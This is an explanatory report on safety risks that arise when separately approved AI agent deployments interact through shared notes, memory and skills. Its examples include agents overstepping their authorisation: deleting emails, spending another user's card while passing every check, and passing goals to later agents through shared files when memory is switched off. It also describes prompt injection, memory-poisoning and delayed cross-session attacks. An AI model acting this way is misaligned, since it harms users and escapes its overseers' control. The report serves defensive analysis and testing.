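# Risks that only appear when separately approved AI deployments interact

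## What is approved when an AI deployment is approved

An AI deployment is one AI system at work for a stated purpose, together with its model, instructions, tools, data access and users. Companies and public bodies usually decide on deployments one at a time. A reviewer looks at what the system is for, what it can reach and how it performed in tests, then approves it, rejects it or approves it with conditions. An organisation can make dozens of sound decisions this way without anyone reviewing the systems together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They point out that business units automate their own work separately, although the work overlaps. For example, an agent that processes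 new hires has to coordinate with the IT agents that grant access and the finance agents that set up payroll.

An agent, in this sense, is a language model running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through tools such as a mail client or a database, observes the result and repeats (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in.

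Agents often keep stored state, meaning memory, files, prompts, skills (reusable procedures) or settings that outlast one task and shape later ones. Stored state can change a system's behaviour after the approval review, even if the model and code stay the same.

Many agents also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents or web pages and add them to the model's input before it answers. This makes prompt injection possible, where a model wrongly treats text in a document or message as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the example of a phishing email with hidden prompts that get a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. A web page found through a search can contain such text too.

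### The parts of an approval

Approvals vary in form, but five parts recur: what is being approved, its purpose, the operating environment the reviewer assumes, the supporting evidence, and the conditions of approval.

Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), federal officials draw an "authorization boundary" around a set of components and authorise everything inside it as one system. The components are generally under the same direct management, according to a passage quoted by the software firm Rise8. This makes sense for accountability, since someone has to be able to fix what fails. However, two systems with different managers will tend to get separate boundaries, and a file or message that passes between them will be at the edge of both.

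The White House's rules for federal agencies, set out in the Office of Management and Budget memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), give a fairly typical list of requirements for purpose and evidence. Agencies must carry out impact assessments that cover intended purpose and benefits, data quality, potential societal impacts and cost, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). They must also test high-impact AI before deployment, and pause or stop using it if it falls short of the minimum requirements, according to a summary in the National Law Review. These items mostly describe the use case under review.

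Some company approvals rely more on conditions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes one of the more detailed public examples. The automation company Dayos wanted an agent to handle its internal IT tickets. Staff scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles the lowest tier, 60% of tickets, without an engineer. That tier includes password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample about every two weeks. The agent proposes fixes for another 30%, but an engineer has to approve them. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes production deployments and security changes.

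This work is careful but incomplete. Dayos classes an access grant as fully reversible, which is true when nothing else happens. But if another agent uses the new access before anyone withdraws it, that agent's actions may be impossible to undo, and none of the three questions covers this.

Other deployments are part of an approval's assumed surroundings, meaning what the reviewer takes for granted about the world outside the boundary: who writes the documents that the system reads, who acts on its output, and what else has access to the same accounts. A reviewer can easily make such an assumption when using IMDA's list of risk factors, which treats an agent that can only access an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted internal teams as less risky than one that can read the open web. The lower rating is reasonable on the day of the review, but it depends on who edits the knowledge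 base, and that can change while the agent stays the same.

Evidence and conditions can also cover neighbouring systems, but someone first has to take those systems into account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise testers to vary the presence or absence of other agents, which requires knowing which agents to add. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, confines the agents inside vendors' products to those vendors' own platforms by default, because actions across platforms may not have been exhaustively tested. This condition applies to each product, but it is based on a judgement about the systems around it.

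### Two deployments that pass review

Suppose a company approves two deployments a few months apart. Deployment A reads incoming mail and writes summaries to the company's shared notes, but it cannot pay anyone. Deployment B reads those notes and pays invoices up to €5,000, but it does not receive outside mail.

| Part of the approval | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Thing approved | Agent with access to the inbox and permission to write to shared notes | Agent with access to shared notes and the payment system |
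| Purpose | Keep staff up to date on incoming mail | Pay routine invoices |
| Assumed surroundings | Employees read the notes and decide what to do | Employees write the notes |
| Evidence | Accurate summaries of test mail; no tool that moves money | Correct payments on past invoices; no contact with outside mail |
| Conditions | No replies, no payments | €5,000 limit per invoice |

Then someone posing as a supplier emails to say that the supplier's bank account has changed. A summarises the email correctly. B looks up the supplier in the notes, finds the new account number, and sends the next €4,800 there. Both agents did their jobs and stayed within their permissions. The fraud worked without a prompt injection, although an injected instruction could have taken the same route.

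Each reviewer's assumption was true until the other deployment started. B's reviewer assumed that employees would write the notes, but A now writes some of them. A's reviewer assumed that employees would read the notes and decide, but B now acts on them directly. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a similar result in general form: two agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden outcome can sometimes reach it together.

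### A test with four configurations

An interaction hazard is a possible harm that is absent when each deployment runs without the other and present when they run together. One can check for this using a design from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies changes inside a single agent whose stored state keeps evolving. In its introductory example, one change adds a user, Bob, to an authorised group, and a separate change adds a bank account to the agent's memory. An existing rule gives the group access to stored accounts. Either change is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

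Zhang and colleagues run each task in four configurations: the original agent (00), the first change alone (10), the second alone (01), and both (11). They count a failure only if the first three are safe and the last is not, and they inspect the tool calls and other actions to confirm that the bad behaviour arises only from the combination. They also require that the agent can still do its job with each change alone.

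The same design works for whole deployments. If H is 1 when the harm occurs and 0 otherwise, an interaction hazard is a case where H(00) = H(10) = H(01) = 0 and H(11) = 1. In the mail-and-payment example, the harm is that an outsider's text changes a payment with no employee in between.

| Configuration | What happens to the false bank details | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 00, neither deployment | An employee reads the mail and decides whether to pay | No |
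| 10, only A | A puts them in the notes; an employee reads the notes and decides whether to pay | No |
| 01, only B | An employee reads the mail and decides whether to enter them in the notes that B uses | No |
| 11, both | A puts them in the notes and B pays | Yes |

The result of the strict test depends on how the harm is worded. Employees fall for fake invoices too, so if the harm were simply "money goes to a fraudster", it could already occur in configuration 00 and the test would detect nothing. A reviewer who cares mainly about money lost should instead compare rates, checking whether the two deployments together add more losses than the sum of what each adds alone. This is the case if p(11) − p(00) is larger than [p(10) − p(00)] + [p(01) − p(00)], where p is how often the loss occurs in each configuration.

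A zero in the table is also an estimate, because language models can act differently on identical prompts. A hundred independent runs without harm are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true harm rate of about 3%. At that rate, a system that pays invoices all day could cause harm repeatedly.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, uses a looser definition. It defines emergent systemic risk as a collective property that arises from interaction, reduces safety, reliability or accountability, and cannot be detected by evaluating single models. This includes broad patterns such as drift across large groups of models. The four-configuration test covers fewer risks, but it requires the reviewer to specify the deployments, the harm and the runs.

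### Defects that spread

The test requires each deployment to do its own job properly, because otherwise it would count many ordinary faults as interaction hazards. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which a model makes up an inventory figure and later steps order far too much or too little stock. This is an ordinary fault, even though the bad order appears only when the ordering system is running, because the inventory system is already failing at its own task. The owner of the inventory system can fix it without involving anyone else.

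A can't be repaired this way, because leaving out the supplier's new bank details would make its summary worse. Someone could change what A marks as coming from outside or what B accepts as grounds for a payment, but they would have to look at both systems to see that either change was needed.

Some failures come partly from one deployment and partly from its interaction with others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation checks only at first deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. Most of this is a defect in one deployment, because the agent had too much access and the attacker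 could have misused that access even if no other agents were running. The other agents' reliance on its outputs widens the damage, and that reliance developed after the only permission check.

Reid and colleagues note that many, though not all, of the failures in their 2026 report spread or amplify failures that single agents already have. An incident involving several agents is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that separate review missed an interaction.

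### Routes from one deployment to another

A coupling is any route by which one deployment changes what another knows or does. Reid and colleagues use "link" in nearly the same sense, for any channel through which one agent affects another, whether a structured call, a message in plain language or a file system both can read and write.

A and B interact through stored state, in the shared notes, but they could also interact in other ways. B could call A directly to request the latest information from a supplier. A could publish its summaries on a page that B later retrieves in a search. An employee could copy text from one into the other. Both could depend on the same model or software package from one supplier, so that one bad update changes both at once. The approval of B could also rest on an assumption about another party's system, for instance that the company's mail provider filters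 out fraud. Who can control a coupling depends on whether it stays inside one organisation, falls under an agreement between several, or runs over the open internet.

### How common coupled deployments were in mid-2026

There is little evidence on this. The most useful account comes from Reid and colleagues, who consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and startups that supply agents. They thank ten people for those consultations, so their account is an informed impression of an early market rather than a survey.

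They found two main patterns. Inside organisations, agents helped staff with coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a program could check the output. With customers, companies used narrow agents with strict limits, for example to extract structured information from submitted documents or to answer queries using a handbook. Organisations rarely connected agents deliberately, and the group had yet to see one do so across several business functions through explicit protocols. Some customer-facing systems chained several agents, but typically one agent passed a query and its full original context to a specialist agent in a single hand-off, which left little room for misunderstanding. Coding tools were the main exception, since they start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel.

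Agents can meet without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues observe that productivity agents working for different people in an organisation may encounter each other through shared documents, calendars or codebases. Suppliers are also building agents into everyday office software, so non-technical staff have them by default. A and B meet in this way. Because nobody connected them, there is no protocol to inspect and probably no diagram that shows the connection. The rarity of planned multi-agent systems is therefore only modest reassurance about interaction hazards, because unplanned contact lacks the owner that a planned link would have had.

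Consumer agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes pursue open-ended requests with a lot of freedom, and people can install them without going through a risk or compliance department. By mid-2026, such agents were starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. A company's fully reviewed agent may therefore interact with outside agents that were approved only by the people who installed them.

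## Why parts that pass separately can fail together

In the mail-and-payment example, each agent has only part of what the fraud requires. In March 2026 Spera built a small mathematical model around this idea. The model shows precisely when separate approval is enough, but it covers only some kinds of interaction.

### Capabilities, rules and closure

In the model, a capability is anything a system can do or obtain, such as reading outside mail or making a payment. Each rule has the form "all of these capabilities together give that one". The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything one can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. The reviewer names some forbidden capabilities, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

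Two rules are enough for the mail-and-payment example:

- Rule 1: *outside mail* + *write notes* → *outsider's text in notes*
- Rule 2: *outsider's text in notes* + *read notes* + *pay* → *steered payment*

Steered payments are forbidden. A payment is steered if an outsider's text has changed it with no employee in between. Deployment A starts with *outside mail* and *write notes*, and Deployment B starts with *read notes* and *pay*.

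Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter, which starts at the number of inputs the rule needs. It then takes the available capabilities one at a time and lowers the counter of every rule that needs the one in hand. When a counter reaches zero, the rule's output joins the queue. With both deployments running, it goes like this:

| Capability taken | Rule 1 still needs | Rule 2 still needs | Newly reached |
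|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 3 | |
| Outside mail | 1 | 3 | |
| Write notes | 0 | 3 | Outsider's text in notes |
| Read notes | 0 | 2 | |
| Pay | 0 | 1 | |
| Outsider's text in notes | 0 | 0 | Steered payment |

For A alone, the algorithm derives *outsider's text in notes* and then stops, because rule 2 still needs two inputs. For B alone, rule 2 lacks one input. Each deployment is therefore safe by this definition, but the combination is not.

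The calculation is fast, because the number of steps grows no faster than n + mk for n capabilities and m rules of at most k inputs each. Writing down the rules is the hard part. B's reviewer believes that employees write the notes, so they have no reason to include rule 1. Without that rule, the closure of the combination shows no problem. Reviewers can use the model to work out the consequences of what they know about their systems, but not to discover a coupling they haven't noticed.

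### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

The general result, Theorem 9.2 in Spera's paper, is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and the single rule u₁ + u₂ → f. The rule requires both u₁ and u₂, so the closure of {u₁} is just {u₁} and the closure of {u₂} is just {u₂}. Neither closure contains f, so both sets are safe. Their union is unsafe because the closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}.

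This example is the whole proof, and no smaller one exists. With two capabilities, one of them forbidden, the only safe sets are the empty set and the set containing only the other capability, and their union is also safe.

Spera concedes that the mathematics is neither new nor deep. Logicians have long worked with rules of this form, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions to gain more than anyone meant to give them. Spera claims to have stated the result precisely for AI agents. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, an established database language, so existing database methods apply to it.

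The theorem shows that deployments can each pass separately and still fail together, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that together allow a forbidden outcome, and no longer do once any one is removed. The mail-and-payment example has three:

- {*outside mail*, *write notes*, *read notes*, *pay*}
- {*outsider's text in notes*, *read notes*, *pay*}
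- {*steered payment*}

The third is trivial, but the second is useful to B's reviewer because it shows that any other deployment that copies outside text into the notes, such as one that saves web search results there, would cause the same problem in A's place.

By Spera's Theorem 11.2, a group of agents of any size is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. A pool that contains an unsafe set is itself unsafe because adding capabilities never shrinks a closure. Conversely, an unsafe pool can be reduced by discarding capabilities for as long as the rest stays unsafe. This must eventually stop, and what remains is a minimal unsafe set. The result doesn't depend on which agent has which capability, so five agents with one capability each are as unsafe as two agents that split the same five.

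*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples from skills that people can download from a public registry called ClawHub and install in an agent. It sorts what skills can do into eight capabilities and lists ten forbidden patterns. For instance, an agent that can both read files and send data over the network could steal data, and one that can both write files and start programs could install a lasting backdoor. Three of the ten patterns are not minimal. One of these combines access to credentials, file reading and network sending, but the last two are already forbidden as a pair. When Wang and colleagues removed the three longer patterns, they flagged the same number of skill pairs.

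Checking whether a given unsafe set is minimal is easy. A reviewer computes the closure of the whole set, which should contain something forbidden, and then the closure with each member left out in turn, none of which should. For a set of four capabilities, this takes five closures. Spera classes this check as coNP-complete in Theorem 9.4, which would mean nobody knows a fast method for it. Since the method above is fast, that can't be right unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The full list of minimal unsafe sets can be very long, however. If a forbidden outcome needs 20 ingredients and each has two interchangeable sources, there are over a million ways to choose the sources, and each is a minimal unsafe set. A reviewer doesn't need the list to judge a particular group, because one closure of the group's pooled capabilities gives the answer.

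It is also safer to compute closures with software than by hand. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), describes a telecom company's customer service with 12 capabilities. It presents a billing agent and a payment agent as safe separately but unsafe together, because reading both billing data and payment data allows a forbidden bulk export of accounts. But the paper's other rules let any agent that can classify a customer's request read billing data, and any agent that can also look up the customer read payment data. Both agents start out able to classify requests and look up customers, so each can reach the export alone.

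The paper lists two minimal unsafe sets, but its rules produce five. One of the missing sets contains only classifying requests and looking up customers. The proposed safety gate compares an agent's starting capabilities with the list, so it would let through a session that can export the accounts.

### When separate approval is enough

If every rule has only one input, then cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), so two deployments together reach exactly what they reach separately.

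The union certainly reaches everything that A or B reaches alone. To see that it reaches nothing else, take any capability in cl(A ∪ B) and trace it back. It was there at the start, or one rule with one input produced it, and that input was there at the start or came from one earlier capability, and so on. The chain never branches, so it ends at a single starting capability, which belongs to A or to B. The deployment that holds it could have gone down the whole chain by itself. If A and B are both safe, their union is therefore safe, and the same goes for any number of deployments. (Spera states this only for closures that don't overlap, but the argument doesn't need that condition.)

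Reviewing deployments separately is fine for some harms. For example, each chatbot either can insult a customer or can't, so each can be checked for that separately.

When rules need several inputs, a company can still make separate approval sound by withholding at least one member of every minimal unsafe set from all its deployments, so that no group of them can assemble a complete set. Taking *pay* away from every agent would prevent the fraud, but it would also make B useless. A narrower restriction would let agents pay only into accounts that an employee has entered. Each deployment's reviewer could check that condition without knowing what else is running.

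### How often the ingredients come together

Spera reports that 383 of 900 recorded tool-use traces, or 42.6%, contain at least one joint dependency, meaning a step that needs several earlier capabilities at once. The traces come from two public benchmarks, with rates of 47.4% in one and 36.5% in the other. Joint dependencies can be harmless. In Spera's illustration, a travel agent needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary. The 42.6% figure is therefore not the share of agent tasks with a hidden hazard.

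The count also has problems. A program identified most of the dependencies, people checked a tenth of the traces, and the planned replications on two other datasets were still pending when the paper appeared. *Capability Safety as Datalog* attributes the same 42.6% to a telecom deployment, which contradicts the first paper. It also describes a second figure, 38.2%, as cases where two safe sets combined to reach something forbidden. In the first paper, these were cases where a simple planner started a step before all its inputs were ready, so neither figure measures interaction hazards.

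Wang and colleagues counted combinations of skills that match a forbidden pattern. Of 1,520 skills, 651 matched no pattern by themselves. A text-matching program flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills as dangerous when installed together. The program was deliberately oversensitive and could label a skill as having a capability that its description only mentioned. Its labels also agreed poorly with a language model's on a sample of 50 skills.

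To correct for this, the researchers sampled 200 cases in which a pair matched a pattern. Two language models assessed each case, and a person then reviewed it. After weighting by how common each pattern was, the researchers estimated that about 18% of the matches were real risks, with a 95% interval from 11% to 27%. That is very roughly 4% of all pairs, if the patterns a pair matches tend to be valid or invalid together.

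A rate of 4% is high for a registry where people install whatever they like, but it doesn't carry over directly to separate deployments, because skills in one agent share a session and each can use what the others bring. Two deployments share only what their coupling passes between them. On the other hand, more than half of the skills were left out of the pairs because they already matched a forbidden pattern on their own.

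The combination of installed skills determines what a model can do, but the model may not attempt it. Wang and colleagues installed the same pairs of skills on three Claude models and asked each model to download and run a program. Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for both steps in all nine trials, Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine, and Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused in one. A separate test scored the replies of six models from other companies, without giving them real tools. Those models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a dangerous pair installed and in 17 of 18 with no skills installed. In these tests, what a model attempted depended mostly on the model and the request.

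This is only partly reassuring for the payment fraud. The researchers' request was suspicious in itself, so a cautious model had a reason to refuse it, but B receives a routine invoice and has no such reason.

### Why adding one capability at a time misleads

Another of Spera's results, Theorem 8.4, is wrong for a reason that is relevant to approvals. It claims that a closure grows with diminishing returns as capabilities are added, a property mathematicians call submodularity. This would mean that a capability never adds more to the closure of a large set than to the closure of a smaller set inside it.

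The three-capability example from Theorem 9.2 is a counterexample to diminishing returns. Starting from the empty set, adding u₁ or u₂ alone makes the closure grow by 1, but adding both makes it grow by 3, because together they also add f. With diminishing returns, adding both could make it grow by at most 1 + 1 = 2.

Spera uses the claim to guarantee that a greedy method, which always picks the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. The companion paper applies this to choosing which products to offer customers. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, and without them greedy choice can do very badly. Suppose u₁ and u₂ unlock 100 further capabilities, but only together, while x and y each unlock one. A greedy planner with two picks takes x and y, for a total gain of 4, counting the picks themselves. Picking u₁ and u₂ would have gained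 102.

An approver who judges each new deployment by what it adds when it arrives has the same problem. A came first and added only summaries. If B had come first, it would have added only payments. Whichever comes second also makes the fraud possible, but a review that looks only at the new deployment's own tools misses this and gives both a low risk score.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, adding a capability never makes a system safer. This assumption makes the group test simple, but it also excludes several familiar kinds of failure.

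The loss of a safeguard is one thing the model cannot represent. Suppose the company adds deployment C, which holds any payment to an account that changed within the past week. A and B are unsafe as a pair, but with C they may be safe. The model cannot represent this because the closure of A, B and C always contains the closure of A and B. It also cannot represent what happens if another deployment tidies the notes and deletes the dates that C depends on. A modeller could treat "C is off" as a capability, but switching C on would then have to delete that capability, and no rule in the model deletes anything.

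The model also leaves out timing. Two purchasing agents might each check a shared budget of €10,000, find it untouched, and spend €8,000. If one had spent its share before the other checked, the second would have stopped. A modeller can add a rule that the two agents together cause an overspend, but that rule predicts an overspend even if they always take turns.

The model can't represent feedback loops either. Two shops might each use a pricing agent that sets its price 5% above the competitor's. If a person sets the competitor's price, each agent settles 5% above it. If both agents are running, the price rises about sevenfold after 40 moves. A closure adds "raises its price" to the set only once, so further rounds don't change the set.

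In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera acknowledges some of these gaps. The equivalence doesn't directly cover revocable capabilities, rules that work only some of the time, or capabilities whose meaning depends on context. A clean closure is therefore evidence against only those hazards whose ingredients accumulate and stay available.

### An older result about secrecy

Computer security researchers ran into a related problem in the 1980s. They wanted to combine smaller, already verified systems into large ones that could handle both secret and public information without leaking secrets. A central property was noninterference, which roughly means that nothing users with secret access do affects what public users see. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting two systems that each have this property can produce a system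 that lacks it.

Two devices can leak information when connected to each other even if neither leaks it separately. Suppose device 1 receives secret messages from its users and exchanges dummy messages with a neighbour. Every evening it announces whether the total number of messages was odd or even. Because it sends a random number of dummies, the announcement reveals nothing about the secret messages. Device 2 has no users and only exchanges dummies with a neighbour. It also announces whether their number was odd or even, and its own random dummies hide how many it received. If the two devices are connected to each other, both count the same dummies, so their announcements differ exactly when the number of secret messages was odd. Anyone who hears both announcements learns whether that number was odd or even, although neither device has changed.

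Later research found that some stronger properties do survive when systems are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) shows that connecting systems preserves restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) shows the same for separability, which roughly requires the secret and public sides of a system to behave as if they were independent.

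McLean also traced much of the trouble to feedback. Several properties still hold when one system passes its output to the next, but can fail when output also flows back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a way to connect systems that preserves it even with feedback. In the mail-and-payment example, information flows only from A to B. There would be feedback if B logged its payments in the notes and A used those notes for later summaries.

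A company can still approve parts separately if it can find a property to check that holds when the parts are connected and still lets them do their jobs. Some privacy guarantees, for example, combine across products in a known way. Separability between outside mail and payments would have prevented the fraud, but a payment agent that ignores everything suppliers write can't pay a new supplier. These theorems also require an exact description of everything each component might do, which reviewers rarely have for ordinary software and don't have for a language model.

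Even specialist tools commonly prove properties that may not hold once systems are connected. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld examined a secrecy condition that several practical program checkers enforce, including Jif and SPARK Examiner. They found that two systems can each meet this condition and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

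### Counting the combinations

If separate approval isn't enough, deployments can be tested in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty deployments form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more.

Testing every pair of the 20 deployments is feasible. The four-configuration test needs a run with no deployments, a run with each one alone and a run with each pair. That makes 211 configurations, or 21,100 runs if each is run 100 times. Adding the triples brings the total to 135,100 runs, and testing every combination would take about 105 million. Tests also have to be repeated when one deployment gets a new model, because the change puts in doubt the results for 19 pairs, 171 triples and about half of all the combinations. Testers can cover many combinations with fewer runs, but they first need some idea of how many deployments a dangerous combination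 involves.

If the largest minimal unsafe set has k members, any unsafe group of deployments contains an unsafe subgroup of at most k, because one deployment is enough to supply each member. Wang and colleagues' forbidden patterns all have exactly two members once the three redundant patterns are removed. Under their policy, checking every skill and every pair of skills therefore covers every larger set.

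In the model, an even quicker method is to compute one closure for all 20 deployments together. If it contains nothing forbidden, every smaller combination is safe too, so one calculation replaces a million. This shortcut doesn't work for live tests. A test with all 20 deployments running might find no fraud because C holds the suspicious payments, but A and B would still be unsafe when C is down for maintenance.

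## Shared memory, files and settings

The payment fraud doesn't require A and B to run at the same time. A could put the false bank details in the notes in March, and B could use them in May. Stored state connects the two deployments in four steps:

1. A reads the supplier's email and writes a summary to the notes, as its approval allows.
2. The note keeps the account number but not where it came from, so it looks the same as a note by an employee.
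3. The note stays in the file after A has finished, while the email disappears into an archive.
4. B reads the note with a permission that A never had, and pays.

B has no access to the mailbox, so it can judge the note only by its wording. An employee who had doubts could have asked a colleague or looked up the email.

### Entries that lose their origin

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often the second step happens. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. The user stated a claim directly in one history of each pair, while in the other the same claim came from elsewhere, such as a third party's report that the user lives in Seattle, and the user never confirmed it. Language models then condensed each history into memory entries, using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from widely used memory software.

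The researchers tried each set of instructions with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model saved some unconfirmed claims in a way that implied more authority than their source had. In the remaining combination, the model avoided this only because it saved no unconfirmed claims. On average, the models saved 26.0% of unconfirmed claims and overstated the authority of about two thirds of those, or 17.8% of all unconfirmed claims.

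When Zhan and colleagues gave models memory entries without a source, the models went on to take an unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases. In a separate test that covered both writing the memory and acting on it, automatic source labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. The agents completed about 40% of the legitimate tasks with or without labels.

Whether a missing source is an ordinary defect or part of an interaction hazard depends on what the writer's approval requires. If A only has to give employees accurate summaries, it is working as approved. If it must also give a source for every payment detail, the omission is a defect in A that its owner can fix alone. That requirement takes little effort, but a reviewer who expects only employees to read the notes has little reason to add it.

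Memory can also record permissions incorrectly. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026), one model maintained a memory and another acted on it without seeing the original messages. In one example, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee up to $6,000, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record with no authority over permissions lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model maintaining the memory adds refreshments to the permission, and the buyer's next order for them appears legitimate.

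In tests with no attacker, writers that updated structured memories one step at a time recorded false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Once a false permission was in memory, the acting model followed it in 99.0% of trials. The rate of unauthorised actions averaged 27.7% with step-by-step updates, but only 0.8% when the writer saw the full history at once. Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three steps lowered the average to 4.3%, but this benefit could disappear quickly. In one purchasing test, the rate was 2.5% right after a rebuild that covered the misleading records, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

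An origin label may miss such errors, because an entry can cite a genuine approval but misstate its scope. Cerruti and colleagues also found that some safeguards blocked legitimate actions.

Similar losses have occurred in real use. Cerruti and colleagues describe a February 2026 case in which an email agent condensed its working history and lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. It then deleted over two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a report from a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that a summary had presented the assistant's plan as the user's authorisation. Each case involved a single agent, so neither is an interaction hazard, but the same loss could affect any other system that reads the summary.

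### One user's entry in another user's task

Companies often let one agent serve many people from a shared memory. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user of a hospital database tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition and later applies it when a colleague uses "last year" to mean the calendar year.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. They gave the agent related tasks that it could complete correctly without the saved entry. With the entry in memory, 57% to 71% of runs failed, depending on the dataset. In one of two hospital databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so users would have had no warning. The team chose conventions that could cause errors and used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, so these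 rates don't show how often this happens in an ordinary office.

Rewriting memory entries before saving them cut failures from 57% to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace, where the memory consisted of conversation, but only from 60% to 41% in one of the hospital databases. In that database, the agent also saved program code, and the convention remained in the code after the rewriter had removed it from the text.

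A wrong entry does damage only if several things happen in turn. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, separated these for passwords in a simulated set of apps with 99 users:

P(account changed) = P(password retrieved) × P(password used, given retrieved) × P(account changed, given used)

In the main setup, the shared memory returned another user's password for 84.7% of the apps that a task needed. However, agents rarely used these passwords. One model did so in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in 3 of 60 with another. So and colleagues then created a harder case, in which the memory lacked the user's own password for one app and presented someone else's password as the user's. Each of the seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, used the wrong password in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs.

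Naming the password's owner in each entry cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs in paired tests that were otherwise identical. Writing the wrong owner's name restored much of the misuse, so the name has to come from an authenticated login. A label at the end of the line worked far less well for some models. In one run, an agent ignored such a label and bought earbuds with another user's saved card, yet passed all nine of the task's official checks.

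### Why the delay hides the hazard

A's tester sees a correct summary and B's tester sees a correct payment because neither test covers both the outside email and its later use. Even a tester who knows that B reads the shared notes may find nothing wrong with them on the day of approval.

Suppose one note in 1,000 contains payment details from an outsider. If the tester tries B on 50 existing notes, the chance of including at least one of these is about 5%. If the tester writes the sample notes instead, the chance is zero. After B has read 2,000 notes in normal use, the chance that it has read at least one is about 86%. B's model, code and permissions are the same in all three cases.

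Researchers have started to test whether attacks can carry over from one session to another through an agent's memory. *MemHarmBench* (2026) exposes an agent to a malicious instruction in one session, then gives it a legitimate task in another. The second session doesn't contain the original instruction, so the instruction can affect the task only through memory. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that leading agents remained vulnerable to such delayed attacks even when attacks within a single interaction rarely succeeded against them. A good result on a one-session test is therefore weak evidence that an agent with memory is secure.

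In *Hidden in Memory*, a study of AI assistants, successfully planted memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations across models. One reason may be that agents examine their own records less carefully than new material. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports this pattern for most of the models it covers, with Claude Opus 4.6 a clear exception.

Switching off an agent's memory feature may not stop it from passing goals to later agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which some agents left goals for a later agent, which could be a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents used shared files instead.

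### Updates that are safe alone

Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest test of safe changes that become unsafe together, applying their four-configuration design to a single agent. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B throughout. Existing methods for self-improving agents produced its new memories, prompts, skills and tools, and there was no attacker.

In their example, the update that authorises Bob and the one that adds the bank account may come weeks apart. The later update looks ordinary to its reviewer, but its effect depends on the earlier one, which has already passed review.

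Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of updates to different components on three benchmarks. A pair was eligible only if the agent passed without either update and with each update alone. For triples, the agent also had to pass with each pair of the three updates.

| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Pairs that failed | Eligible triples | Triples that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
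| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 9 | Not analysed |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

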